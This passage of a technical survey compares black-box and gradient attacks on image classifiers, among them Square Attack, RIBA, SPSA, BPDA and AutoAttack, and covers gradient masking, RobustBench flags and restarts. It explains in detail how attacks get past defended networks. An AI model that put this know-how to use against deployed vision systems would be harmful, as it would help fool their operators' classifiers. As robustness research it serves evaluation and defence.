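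| L2, ε = 5: SimBA-DCT | 35.5% / 651 | 12.7% / 582 | 7.9% / 452 |
| L2, ε = 5: Square Attack | 7.1% / 1,100 | 0.7% / 616 | 0.8% / 377 |

The L∞ test is easy. The median on VGG-16 is one query, so the random stripes fooled the network on at least half of the images before any climbing began. With the radius cut by more than two thirds, to 4/255, the attack failed on 0.5% of images on VGG-16, 0.3% on ResNet-50 and 5.4% on Inception v3, and the average on ResNet-50 rose from 73 to 652 queries. GreedyPixel, which changes single pixels, fooled a ResNet-50 on only 60.0% of images at that radius with 20,000 queries. The two papers ran different tests, but the gap is so wide that changing squares instead of single pixels probably explains much of it.

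The L2 results on Inception v3 show why query averages over successful attacks can be misleading. SimBA-DCT averaged 651 queries and Square Attack 1,100, but SimBA-DCT's average excludes the 35.5% of images on which it failed. On the images where all three attacks succeeded, Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA-DCT 647. Square Attack failed on 7.1% of images, either because the ball contained no damaging perturbation or because the climb missed one. The comparison included no gradient attack, so the results do not show which images may fall into each group.

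Square Attack does not always outperform other attacks. When the attacker had to produce a particular wrong class on Inception v3, the L∞ version succeeded on every image with an average of 4,584 queries, compared with 7,184 for the search of Moon and colleagues. But the L2 version failed on 33.5% of images with a limit of 60,000 queries, while SimBA-DCT failed on 25.5% and gradient estimation on 24.5%.

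Square Attack's success rate also depends on the objective it climbs. Tariolle and Yger ran it on ResNet-50 with ε = 8/255 and up to 15,000 queries. It succeeded on 98.7% of images when climbing the usual attack objective and on 85.0% when climbing the cross-entropy, which allows class drift. Their remedy for drift raised the cross-entropy result to 98.0% but did not improve the result with the usual objective.

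For targeted attacks, however, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the cross-entropy for the target class worked better because it takes all the scores into account. They had first tried the score of the target class minus the highest other score, but the class with that highest score kept changing, and they suspected that successive changes to the image then cancelled one another.

### Newer methods at equal query limits

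Among attacks that need no surrogate or prior training, the closest recent competitor to Square Attack is RIBA, which Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026) present in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*. For every image, the attacker trains two small models from scratch, a critic and an actor. The critic learns from past queries to predict the attack objective for a given perturbation. The actor stores an average and a spread for each input value and draws new perturbations from them. After each query, the attacker updates the critic 40 times and the actor 120 times. RIBA has no accept test, and it needs far more computation between queries than Square Attack, which only draws a square.

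Krone and colleagues gave both attacks the same images and a limit of 10,000 queries. The radius was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet.

| Network | Attack | Success | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) | Square Attack | 100% | 147 | 67 |
| | RIBA | 100% | 107 | 50 |
| Inception v3 (ImageNet) | Square Attack | 99.6% | 221 | 31 |
| | RIBA | 99.2% | 239 | 66 |
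| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | Square Attack | 99.9% | 204 | 102 |
| | RIBA | 100% | 311 | 79 |

RIBA clearly wins on CIFAR-10. However, Krone and colleagues tuned its settings on that same network, while Square Attack ran with the settings its developers suggested. On Inception v3, Square Attack does better on all three measures. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, Square Attack averages about 260 queries and RIBA about 317.

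On the hardest 5% of Inception v3 images, RIBA needed 2,069 queries on average and Square Attack needed 2,779. This suggests that a learned model of the objective helps once the early squares have failed. But RIBA also failed on twice as many images, and if the comparison excludes those failures, it is biased in RIBA's favor.

RIBA has the lower median on ViT-B/16, a transformer that does not rely on convolutional filters. Krone and colleagues attribute this to Square Attack's striped start, which suits convolutional networks. Square Attack still has a much lower average, so its squares seem to work well on the harder images even without convolutions.

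*Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (Roith, Bungert and Wacker, 2025) provides a more direct test of the accept rule. Its method maintains a population of candidates, pulls them towards an average that favours the better ones, and adds random noise. When each candidate consisted of 50 squares with adjustable sizes and positions, the method failed on 20.9% of images against Inception v3. When the noise consisted of random squares drawn as in Square Attack, the failure rate fell to 1.2%. Against ResNet-50, this version succeeded on every image with an average of 96 queries.

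Roith and colleagues took Square Attack's figures, 0.3% and 73 queries, from the original paper, so the two sets of images may differ. The gap is also too small to prove that a single climber is better. But using a population brought no visible advantage over the simple accept test, while changing the proposal made a very large difference.

*Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025) reports a different kind of advantage over Square Attack, which is smaller perturbations. In tests on 100 images from each of three collections, Square Attack succeeded on every image. The newer method found much smaller perturbations but succeeded less often on ImageNet. Square Attack's perturbations are bound to be larger because it uses nearly the whole radius by design, but a smaller perturbation is no advantage in a search inside a fixed ball.

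None of these newer methods consistently beats Square Attack at equal query limits when both can use only the network's scores. RIBA does better on one network but has mixed results on another, and Superpixel Attack's lead of about two percentage points came mostly from robust networks.

Attackers with additional knowledge can do better. In *BlackboxBench*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) tested 29 query-based attacks in one codebase under common conditions. They found that methods assisted by surrogate networks were generally more efficient, and the best score-based method, MCG, is one of these. An attacker who already has a suitable surrogate is therefore better off using it, but training one takes work that the query count doesn't include.

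Some published wins over Square Attack come from unequal comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 178 queries on ResNet-50 for its attack, RLAB, and 401 for Square Attack. But the 401 is for a variant of Square Attack with scattered pixels and independent signs. The full attack took 73 queries in the L∞ ball and 616 in the L2 ball. RLAB's perturbations stay within an L2 radius of 5, so 616 is the closer match, and RLAB's figure is still much lower.

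The query counts themselves also differ. Sarkar and colleagues first train an agent on other images, and at each step of the attack they measure how changing each 2 by 2 patch affects the true class's probability. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 12,544 such patches, so if each measurement counted as a query, a single step would exceed the paper's own limit of 3,500. The paper describes this stage as computationally light because a graphics processor can evaluate the patches in parallel, but an attacker who pays for each query would have to pay for every patch.

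## Hill climbing and gradient attacks on defended networks

Most of the networks in the Square Attack comparisons had no defence. When a defended network withstands PGD, it may be robust, or gradient masking may be preventing PGD from finding damaging perturbations. Hill climbing can sometimes expose the masking by finding those perturbations.

### How gradients stop being useful

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence's design can cause gradient masking.

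Broken gradients come from operations that have no usable slope. JPEG compression, for example, rounds numbers, so a tiny change to a pixel often leaves the compressed image exactly the same. Some networks keep only the k largest values in a layer and set the rest to zero, so a small change to the input can alter which values are kept and make the output jump. An attacker with white-box access can run such a defence normally in the forward pass and replace the broken step with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. For JPEG compression, whose output closely resembles its input, the approximation can pass the gradient through unchanged. Athalye and colleagues call this method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA.

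Random gradients arise when a defence resizes, pads or otherwise alters each input at random before classifying it. A gradient computed for one random draw may be wrong for the next, so the attacker averages the gradients of many draws.

Vanishing gradients often come from defences that clean the image in a long optimisation loop before classifying it. The backward pass multiplies the derivatives from every iteration, and the product can shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. The attacker can avoid the loop by searching only among images that the cleaning step would leave unchanged.

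Gradients can also vanish without a loop, as Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, explain. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss ℓ is

∇ℓ = (p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ,

where z stands for the raw scores, p for the probabilities and y for the true class, and the sum runs over the wrong classes. If the true class leads by 200 in raw score, the other probabilities are around e^−200, which is too small for ordinary single-precision arithmetic. The computer stores p_y as 1 and every other probability as 0, so the whole gradient becomes 0.

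One CIFAR-10 network classified 81.30% of images correctly. APGD, the version of PGD that adapts its step size, lowered this only to 79.67% when maximizing cross-entropy, but to 41.16% with a different objective. Dividing all the raw scores by a positive constant also made PGD far more effective, even though it never changes the predicted class.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences presented as robust to white-box attackers at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. None had certified bounds. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking, and the adapted attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

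### Why a finite jump can help

Hill climbing compares the attack objective at two points some distance apart. Suppose that moving one input value by t changes the objective by

t + 0.01·sin(1000t).

The slope is 1 + 10·cos(1000t), which is negative at about 47% of points, where a gradient step would go the wrong way. But Square Attack's L∞ version moves a value by 2ε, or about 0.063 at a radius of 8/255. Raising the value by that much always raises the objective, by between 0.043 and 0.083, because the ripple is too small to reverse the overall rise. Comparing the objective before and after the jump also works on a staircase, where the slope is zero on every step, as long as the jump reaches a new step.

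Hill climbing fails on a plateau, where no available jump changes the scores. Suppose again that the true class leads by 200 in raw score, but the climber receives only probabilities. In single precision, the attack objective is exactly −1 for every candidate until the lead falls to about 17. A square that cuts the lead from 200 to 190 therefore leaves the objective unchanged, and the strict accept test rejects it. With access to the raw scores, the objective would rise from −200 to −190 and the climber would keep the square. The scaling problem that stops PGD on the cross-entropy does not affect the climber, which only compares values.

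Randomness in a network is a problem for both kinds of attack, because a candidate can pass the accept test by luck. Croce and Hein attacked one randomised CIFAR-10 network with a version of Square Attack that averaged 20 forward passes for each proposal. This attack left accuracy at 78.61%, while APGD with averaged gradients cut it to 48.81%.

### Cases that hill climbing wins

The clearest wins are on MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. One is in the 2019 test by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which SignHunter did badly. The test used L2 attacks on a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against L∞ perturbations. The table gives the network's robust accuracy, in per cent, under the other attacks. The attacks without gradients had 10,000 queries per image, and "gradient estimation" is the method from *Prior Convictions*.

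| L2 radius | PGD, 1 run | PGD, 10 runs | PGD, 100 runs | Gradient estimation | SimBA | Square Attack, 1 run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 79.6 | 67.4 | 59.8 | 80.1 | 87.6 | 16.7 |
| 2.5 | 69.2 | 51.3 | 36.0 | 32.4 | 75.8 | 2.4 |
| 3.0 | 57.6 | 29.8 | 12.7 | 12.5 | 58.1 | 0.6 |

At a radius of 2.5, almost every image has a damaging perturbation, but a researcher who ran PGD once would conclude that the network is robust on about two thirds of them. This apparent robustness falls steadily with more restarts, which suggests that some random starting points, though not most, land where the gradient is useful. Avoiding gradients does not guarantee success, since SimBA, which uses no gradients and also has an accept test, did worse than a single run of PGD at all three radii.

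Two other defences, clean logit pairing and logit squeezing, show a similar pattern. Clean logit pairing trains a network to give pairs of unperturbed images similar raw scores, and logit squeezing penalises large raw scores. Earlier researchers had broken both, but needed up to 10,000 restarts of PGD. Andriushchenko and colleagues gave Square Attack one run of up to 20,000 queries. The table again shows robust accuracy in per cent.

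| Defence and L∞ radius | PGD, 1 run | PGD, many runs | Square Attack, 1 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing, MNIST, 0.3 | 62.4 | 4.1 (10,000 runs) | 6.1 |
| Logit squeezing, MNIST, 0.3 | 70.6 | 5.0 (10,000 runs) | 2.6 |
| Clean logit pairing, CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 2.8 | 0.0 (100 runs) | 0.2 |
| Logit squeezing, CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 27.0 | 1.7 (100 runs) | 7.2 |

Square Attack beat a single run of PGD in all four cases, but PGD with many restarts beat Square Attack in three of them. Gradients on these networks are therefore unreliable, but an attack can still use them.

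One digit network has a certified bound, which limits how far hill climbing's estimate can be from the true robust accuracy. At an L∞ radius of 0.3, the network's robust accuracy is provably at least 93.32%. Croce and Hein ran Square Attack once, with 5,000 queries per image, and measured 93.97%, so the climb missed a damaging perturbation on at most 65 of the 10,000 test images. Their best gradient attack gave 94.88%. Square Attack gave the lowest robust accuracy on eight of the nine digit networks they tested and tied for the lowest on the ninth.

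Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, exposed masked gradients with another method that needs only the network's outputs. Their method, SPSA, estimates gradients and is not hill climbing. At each step the attacker draws several random lists v of +1s and −1s, queries the network at x + cv and x − cv for a small distance c, and computes

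v · [g(x + cv) − g(x − cv)] / (2c).

SPSA averages the estimates from all the lists of random signs and uses the result as the gradient. The attacker steps along it and projects back into the ball, without checking whether the step improved the loss. SPSA can cope with some broken gradients because it measures the loss at points a finite distance c from the current input.

SPSA cut the accuracy of an ImageNet classifier defended by JPEG compression to 0%, whereas perturbations computed on the undefended network had left it at 15%. SPSA also cut the accuracy of PixelDefend, a defence that cleans images in an optimisation loop, from 75% to about 10% on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues reached a similar 9% against PixelDefend with BPDA, a very different attack.

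On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, by contrast, PGD left 47% accuracy and SPSA 51%, and SPSA succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of images. Uesato and colleagues took this as a sign, though far from conclusive, that PGD is close to the best possible attack on such networks. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) also used SPSA to test training methods that weight some images more than others. Those methods tended not to improve robustness to SPSA, which the paper attributes to obfuscated gradients.

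### What each part of AutoAttack finds

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that researchers could test a network without tuning anything. It combines four attacks.

1. **APGD on the cross-entropy**, with one run of 100 steps.
2. **Targeted APGD**, with 100 steps towards each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
3. **FAB**, which uses gradients to look for the shortest perturbation that causes a misclassification, again with 100 steps for each of nine classes. It succeeds if that perturbation fits in the ball.
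4. **Square Attack**, with one run of up to 5,000 queries.

APGD starts with a step size of 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the objective. Like a hill climber, it keeps its best result, but it can also take steps that lower the objective.

The targeted version climbs a variant of a new objective, the difference of logits ratio. In its basic form this is

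−(z_y − highest wrong score) / (z₁ − z₃),

where z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest raw scores. For scores of 200, 0 and −100, with the first class correct, it equals −200/300, or about −0.67. Dividing all three scores by 100 gives the same value, so very large scores no longer make the gradient vanish.

In 2020 AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of 49 deterministic networks, and the difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. The next table shows the results of each part of AutoAttack on six adversarially trained networks. The last column is the share of images broken by AutoAttack that Square Attack broke by itself, counting only images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

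| Network and ball | No attack | APGD | Targeted APGD | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Square Attack's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues, L∞ 0.3 | 98.53 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 | 99% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues, L∞ 8/255 | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 79% |
| CIFAR-10, trained with extra unlabelled images, L∞ 8/255 | 89.69 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 | 76% |
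| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 90.83 | 69.62 | 69.24 | 69.46 | 80.92 | 69.24 | 46% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 63.4 | 31.0 | 27.7 | 28.4 | 46.8 | 27.6 | 46% |
| ImageNet, L2 3 | 55.3 | 31.5 | 28.3 | 28.5 | 46.6 | 28.3 | 32% |

On the colour images, Square Attack was by far the weakest of the four attacks, and it missed more than half of the known failures on ImageNet. In the L∞ ball, the share of known failures it found fell as the number of input values grew, which is consistent with the effect of dimension in the linear model. However, the radii and training methods also differed, so dimension may not be the only cause.

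Square Attack added almost nothing to the other attacks on these networks. On the CIFAR-10 network trained with extra images, accuracy was 59.54% under targeted APGD and 59.53% under all four AutoAttack attacks together, so Square Attack broke at most one test image in 10,000 that the others missed. On the ImageNet network in the L∞ ball, it broke at most one such image in 1,000. For all six L2 networks that Croce and Hein tested, targeted APGD matched the full AutoAttack result, so Square Attack added nothing. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, AutoAttack broke 24 more images (0.24 points) than targeted APGD, but FAB or the first APGD run may account for some of those.

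### RobustBench and its warning flag

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) based a public leaderboard on AutoAttack. AutoAttack runs its four attacks in order, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, so Square Attack, which comes last, runs only on images that withstood the other three.

RobustBench does not accept networks whose gradients are generally zero, networks with random outputs, or networks that run an optimisation loop on each input. These rules exclude much of what Athalye and colleagues described, including networks on which hill climbing can have a large advantage. This is partly why Square Attack contributes little on the leaderboard.

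Defenses that follow the rules can still mask gradients, so AutoAttack raises a flag if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 percentage points below the result of the gradient-based attacks. When the paper appeared, only one of more than 120 evaluations carried the flag. On the other CIFAR-10 networks, therefore, at most about 20 of the 10,000 test images withstood the gradient-based attacks but not Square Attack.

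The exception was a network that keeps only the k largest values. Its developers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. Targeted APGD lowered this to 32.34%, and one run of Square Attack lowered it to 20.44%. FAB broke no images.

The flag can miss a defence like MeanSparse (2024), which modifies a network after adversarial training so that internal values close to their average become exactly the average. This removes small variations in those values, along with the slope that a gradient attack needs. On the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, MeanSparse has a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack, the highest of any network. But APGD with BPDA lowers it to 73.10%, below the 73.71% of the network in first place.

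AutoAttack's figure includes a run of Square Attack, so that run missed at least 218 images in 10,000 that the adapted attack broke. The leaderboard shows no warning for the entry. Square Attack's finite jumps didn't help enough here, perhaps because many of them left the internal values inside the flat region.

The same happened on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where RobustBench lists MeanSparse at 44.78% under AutoAttack and 42.25% under the adapted attack. The top-ranked network has no such component, and the best later attack on it improved on AutoAttack by only 0.01 points.

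The higher figure for MeanSparse is still being cited. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 RobustBench networks by their AutoAttack results and names MeanSparse the most robust on CIFAR-10, at 75.28%.

AutoAttack remains the usual test. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it RobustBench's current standard tool. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) says it has made evaluations more reliable, but stresses that reported robustness depends on both the attacks and the protocol.

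Some researchers run only part of AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) keeps Square Attack and both versions of APGD, but drops FAB as too weak and cuts the number of gradient steps from 100 to 40. Its accuracies are about 0.5 points higher than the leaderboard's. On the colour-image networks in the table above, FAB found far more failures than Square Attack, so strength alone would favour keeping FAB. A better reason to keep Square Attack is that it fails under different conditions from APGD.

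### Comparison at equal computing cost

A gradient takes at most about as much computation as four queries, and closer to three for most networks. At three queries per gradient, the first APGD run in AutoAttack uses the equivalent of 300 queries per image, targeted APGD uses 2,700, and FAB probably uses about as many as targeted APGD. Square Attack can use 5,000, nearly half of the total for an image that survives every attack.

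On adversarially trained colour-image networks, gradient attacks find many more failures than hill climbing does. APGD, a gradient attack, lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network to 44.75% with the equivalent of 300 queries, while Square Attack, a hill climber, lowered it only to 53.10% with a limit of 5,000. With the same allowances, the two attacks lowered accuracy on the ImageNet network in the L∞ ball to 31.0% and 46.8% respectively.

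When hill climbing and gradient attacks nearly tied, hill climbing was allowed more queries. The corner search of Moon and colleagues did slightly better than PGD on CIFAR-10, but it could use up to 20,000 queries, while 20 steps of PGD take the equivalent of about 60. GreedyPixel came close to AutoAttack with a limit of 20,000 queries, about twice AutoAttack's maximum.

The order reverses on the digit networks. On Mądry and colleagues' network, targeted APGD used nine times as much computation as the first APGD run, but both left accuracy at 90.57%. Square Attack used nearly twice as much computation as targeted APGD and lowered accuracy to 88.56%.

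The comparison is clearer for logit pairing. The 10,000 PGD runs would have used the equivalent of 30,000 queries even with only one step each, and real runs take many steps. Square Attack used at most 20,000 queries and found nearly as many failures on one digit network and more on the other. In the L2 test, 100 PGD runs use more computation than Square Attack's 10,000 queries if each run has at least 34 steps. PGD still left accuracy at 36.0%, while Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%.

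More queries bring rapidly diminishing returns on these digit networks. Andriushchenko and colleagues also ran Square Attack 50 times per image with 20,000 queries per run, up to a million per image. This lowered the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network to 88.25%, only 0.31 points below the result of a single 5,000-query run. The best white-box result at the time, from researchers with no limit on computing, was 88.13%.

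None of these tests gave both attacks exactly the same allowance. But the differences are large enough to show that gradient attacks need much less computation when the gradients point in a useful direction, and that hill climbing can need less when they do not.

### A routine check or an adapted attack

Athalye and colleagues list better results from black-box attacks than from white-box ones among five signs of masking. A white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can, so if the black-box attack wins, something is wrong with the white-box attack. The other signs are that:

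- one-step attacks beat iterative ones
- random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none
- attacks with no limit on the perturbation still fail on some images
- a larger radius does not raise the success rate.

Running Square Attack routinely checks for the black-box sign. The attack needs no knowledge of how the defence works, and its settings can stay the same for every network. The table shows how well this works in Croce and Hein's results on four CIFAR-10 networks. It gives robust accuracy in per cent, and the last column is the lowest figure that any attack or combination of attacks reached.

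| Defence | No attack | APGD on the cross-entropy | Targeted APGD | Square Attack | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the k largest values | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 20.44 | 7.40 |
| Very large raw scores | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Replacement for the cross-entropy in training | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Regularised input gradients | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 71.43 | 0.26 |

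For the first three networks, Square Attack would have shown a researcher who had relied on the cross-entropy alone that robustness was overestimated. On the third, it showed that the apparent robustness of 89.48% was false, although its own figure of 35.82% was still far too high. On the fourth, Square Attack did much worse than either gradient attack. A researcher who used only Square Attack would have concluded that the network's robust accuracy was 71.43%, when it is almost zero.

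On three of the four networks, changing the gradient attack's objective worked better than switching to a gradient-free attack. Square Attack was needed only on the first network, whose output is discontinuous.

The result of the check also depends on its threshold and on which attacks it compares. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing framework, screens networks for masking before the main evaluation, with a threshold of 0.15 for the discrepancy between white-box and black-box attacks. If this means 15 percentage points of accuracy, the network that keeps the k largest values would fail the screen when the white-box attack is APGD on the cross-entropy (a gap of 19.6 points) but pass when it is targeted APGD (a gap of 11.9 points). AutoAttack's threshold of 0.2 points flags the network in both cases, but a threshold this low will sometimes flag a network whose gradients are merely hard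 to follow in 100 steps.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers had begun to treat the absence of the five signs as enough to rule out masking. They argue that the signs miss some cases, particularly among defences that add random noise to the network. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the signs might not identify all masked gradients.

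The alternative is to adapt an attack to each defence, as with BPDA on MeanSparse. An adapted attack works around the component that spoils the gradient and still uses gradients efficiently everywhere else. But adapting an attack takes time and skill, and two researchers may build attacks of very different strength against the same defence. Croce and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Tramèr and colleagues, who broke several defences that had withstood their own developers' attempts at adapted attacks. Croce and colleagues also note that such attacks are hard to standardise, which makes a fair ranking difficult. They therefore treat the two approaches as complementary on RobustBench and report the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found.

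A gradient-free check is worth running on every new defence because it can reveal, without extra design work, that a gradient attack is failing badly. If the defence contains rounding, flat regions, randomness or an optimisation loop, researchers also need an attack adapted to it, even if the check reveals no problem.

Hill climbing can be part of an adaptive attack. On the network that keeps only the k largest values, Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack 30 times per image, from different random starts, instead of once. Robust accuracy fell from 18.50% under AutoAttack to 7.40%, which means the repeated runs found damaging perturbations for more than half of the images that had survived all four of AutoAttack's attacks.

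## Many runs on one image: does the climb end in different places?

Repeated runs of Square Attack broke many images that had survived a single run, so the result of a climb can depend on its random choices. The runs may stop on separate peaks of different heights, in which case restarts help, or they may all still be climbing the same peak when they stop, in which case longer runs help.

### Local maxima and move sets

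A point is a local maximum if no single move available to the search leads to a higher value. Hansen and Mladenović (2003) point out in *A Tutorial on Variable Neighborhood Search* that a local optimum for one set of moves may not be one for another, whereas a global optimum is a local optimum for every set.

At a corner of the L∞ ball around a CIFAR-10 image, a climber can flip any of 3,072 single coordinates, about 4.7 million pairs or about 4.8 billion triples. Flipping a pair may improve a corner that no single flip improves, as in the two-coordinate example from the linear section. A climber that runs out of queries may stop before it reaches a local maximum even for single flips.

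The choice of moves can greatly affect the results. Hansen and Mladenović describe two standard methods for clustering data points whose error on large problems sometimes exceeded 100%. A new move, which relocates a cluster's centre to one of the data points, improved the results substantially.

### A climb that stops at the decision boundary

Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, ran a hill climber many times on the same images to find out whether the problem has more than one peak. They attacked a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on ImageNet. Their objective is

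−log(probability of the true class) − α‖δ‖₂²,

where the second term penalises large perturbations. Each run has two phases.

1. **Growth.** Starting from δ = 0, the climber picks one colour value of one pixel at random, raises it by a fixed step, and keeps the change if the objective does not fall. It repeats this until the network misclassifies the image.
2. **Refinement.** For each changed value in turn, a binary search looks for the smallest change that still causes a misclassification.

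The climber can only brighten pixels, and the published pseudocode lets each value rise by up to 1, the full brightness range. It therefore does not search a small epsilon-ball. (The binary search also rounds its midpoints down to whole numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1, it can only remove a change completely or leave it as it was.)

The paper is inconsistent about the number of runs per image. The text gives 1,000, one figure caption gives 100, and another gives both.

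On two CIFAR-10 images, some regions stayed unchanged in every run, while other regions changed differently each time. The final objective values also varied for many images. Zarzecki and Arabas argue that all runs would have ended at the same perturbation if the objective had a single peak, and conclude that the problem has many local optima.

That would follow if the runs had continued to a peak, but they stopped at the first misclassification. A linear model shows the difference. Take an image of four black pixels and a two-class classifier whose attack objective, in raw scores, is

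−0.25 + δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ − δ₄.

When each δ is between 0 and 1, the only peak is at (1, 1, 1, 0), where the attack objective is 2.75. The penalty weight used in the reported runs, α = 0.1, does not move this peak. The table shows three possible runs with a step of 0.1 and a binary search that can use fractions.

| Pixels drawn | After growth | After refinement | Squared length | Penalised objective |
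|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2 | (0.2, 0.1, 0, 0) | (0.15, 0.1, 0, 0) | 0.0325 | 0.690 |
| 3, 4, 2, 1 | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0) | (0.05, 0.1, 0.1, 0) | 0.0225 | 0.691 |
| 3, 3, 3 | (0, 0, 0.3, 0) | (0, 0, 0.25, 0) | 0.0625 | 0.687 |

All three runs end at different points on the decision boundary, far below the peak. Pixel 4 never changes, because brightening it lowers the objective. The other three pixels vary between runs. This is the pattern that Zarzecki and Arabas found, on a problem with one peak.

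The final objective values also differ, because the perturbations have different lengths. With ten classes, the values can differ much more, because the true class can have any probability from 10% to 50% at the decision boundary. The first term of the objective can therefore be anywhere from 0.69 to 2.30.

The experiment shows that one image can have many successful perturbations, which use different pixels. The refinement also gets stuck at perturbations of different sizes, but this too can happen on the linear model, where the smallest successful perturbation changes each of the first three pixels by about 0.083. To reach that perturbation from the third run's result, the search would have to lower pixel 3 while raising the other two, but it changes only one pixel at a time.

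Zarzecki and Arabas are probably right that the problem has several local maxima, since the networks are not linear, but their runs don't establish it. A better test would fix the ball, allow changes in both directions, and continue each run past the first misclassification until a full pass over all the single-pixel moves brings no gain. If the final values then differed clearly, there would be several local maxima for those moves. Starting PGD or Square Attack from the lower maxima would show whether larger moves can escape them. The same procedure on a two-class linear model would be a control, because every run there should end at the same corner.

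### PGD from 100,000 starting points

Mądry and colleagues came closer to such a test in 2017, using gradients. They chose five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and started PGD from 100,000 random points in the L∞ ball around each image, continuing each run until the loss levelled off. They did this for both normally and adversarially trained networks.

For each image and network, the final losses fell within a narrow range, with no extreme outliers. The end points were far apart, at about the distance expected between two random points in the ball, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. The loss dipped in the middle of the straight line between two end points but stayed well above the loss at a random point.

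These results suggest many peaks of similar height. They are also evidence against the linear picture for at least some of these networks, because all runs on a nearly linear network should head for the same corner. Hansen and Mladenović note that the local optima in many optimisation problems lie fairly close together, so finding one helps to find others, but that did not hold here.

A dip on the straight line does not prove that two peaks are separate, since a curved path may avoid it. In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) studied pairs of images that an ImageNet classifier assigns to the same class with high confidence. Blends of the two images often had a much higher loss. They adjusted the worst blend slightly by gradient descent, and the two-part path through the adjusted image had low loss almost throughout. When one image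 of the pair was an adversarial example, they had to repeat the procedure on each part of the path. Their images were not confined to an epsilon-ball, but the same method could test whether the end points of PGD lie on one connected ridge.

PGD may also stop short of a peak. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* reports that on robust inputs, PGD with a fixed step size often falls into a cycle. A loss that has levelled off therefore doesn't prove that PGD has reached a local maximum.

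Similar final values also do not show that the runs are near the worst case. For 100,000 random corners on a linear model with 3,072 equally large weights, the rises cluster around zero, and the best is likely to reach only about 8% of the maximum. PGD searches far better than random sampling, but a narrow range of results shows only that the method is consistent.

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no gradient-based attack would find much better maxima than PGD. The conjecture did not cover hill climbing, and Square Attack later did better than PGD on their digit classifier.

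### What restarts buy

Similar losses do not make restarts useless, because an attack needs only one success per image. If each run succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, at least one of R runs succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − q)^R.

If a single run succeeds with probability q = 10%, at least one of twenty runs succeeds 88% of the time. If q = 1%, that falls to 18%, though at least one of a thousand runs almost always succeeds. Restarts therefore help most on images where a run succeeds occasionally. They don't help where q is zero, either because the ball contains no damaging perturbation or because the method can't reach one.

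On the digit network of Mądry and colleagues, increasing the number of PGD runs from one to twenty lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4% with 40 steps per run, and from 91.8% to 89.3% with 100 steps. Compared with a single 40-step run, a single 100-step run lowered accuracy by 1.4 points with 2.5 times the computation, while twenty 40-step runs lowered it by 2.8 points with 20 times the computation.

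The gains from extra restarts shrink quickly on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), going from 5 restarts to 20 lowered robust accuracy by only about 0.2%. The drop was larger in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), from 57.2% with a single run to 52.9% with 1,000 restarts of the same length. But the 52.9% was measured on a subset of 1,000 test images, where chance alone could easily move the result by a point or two.

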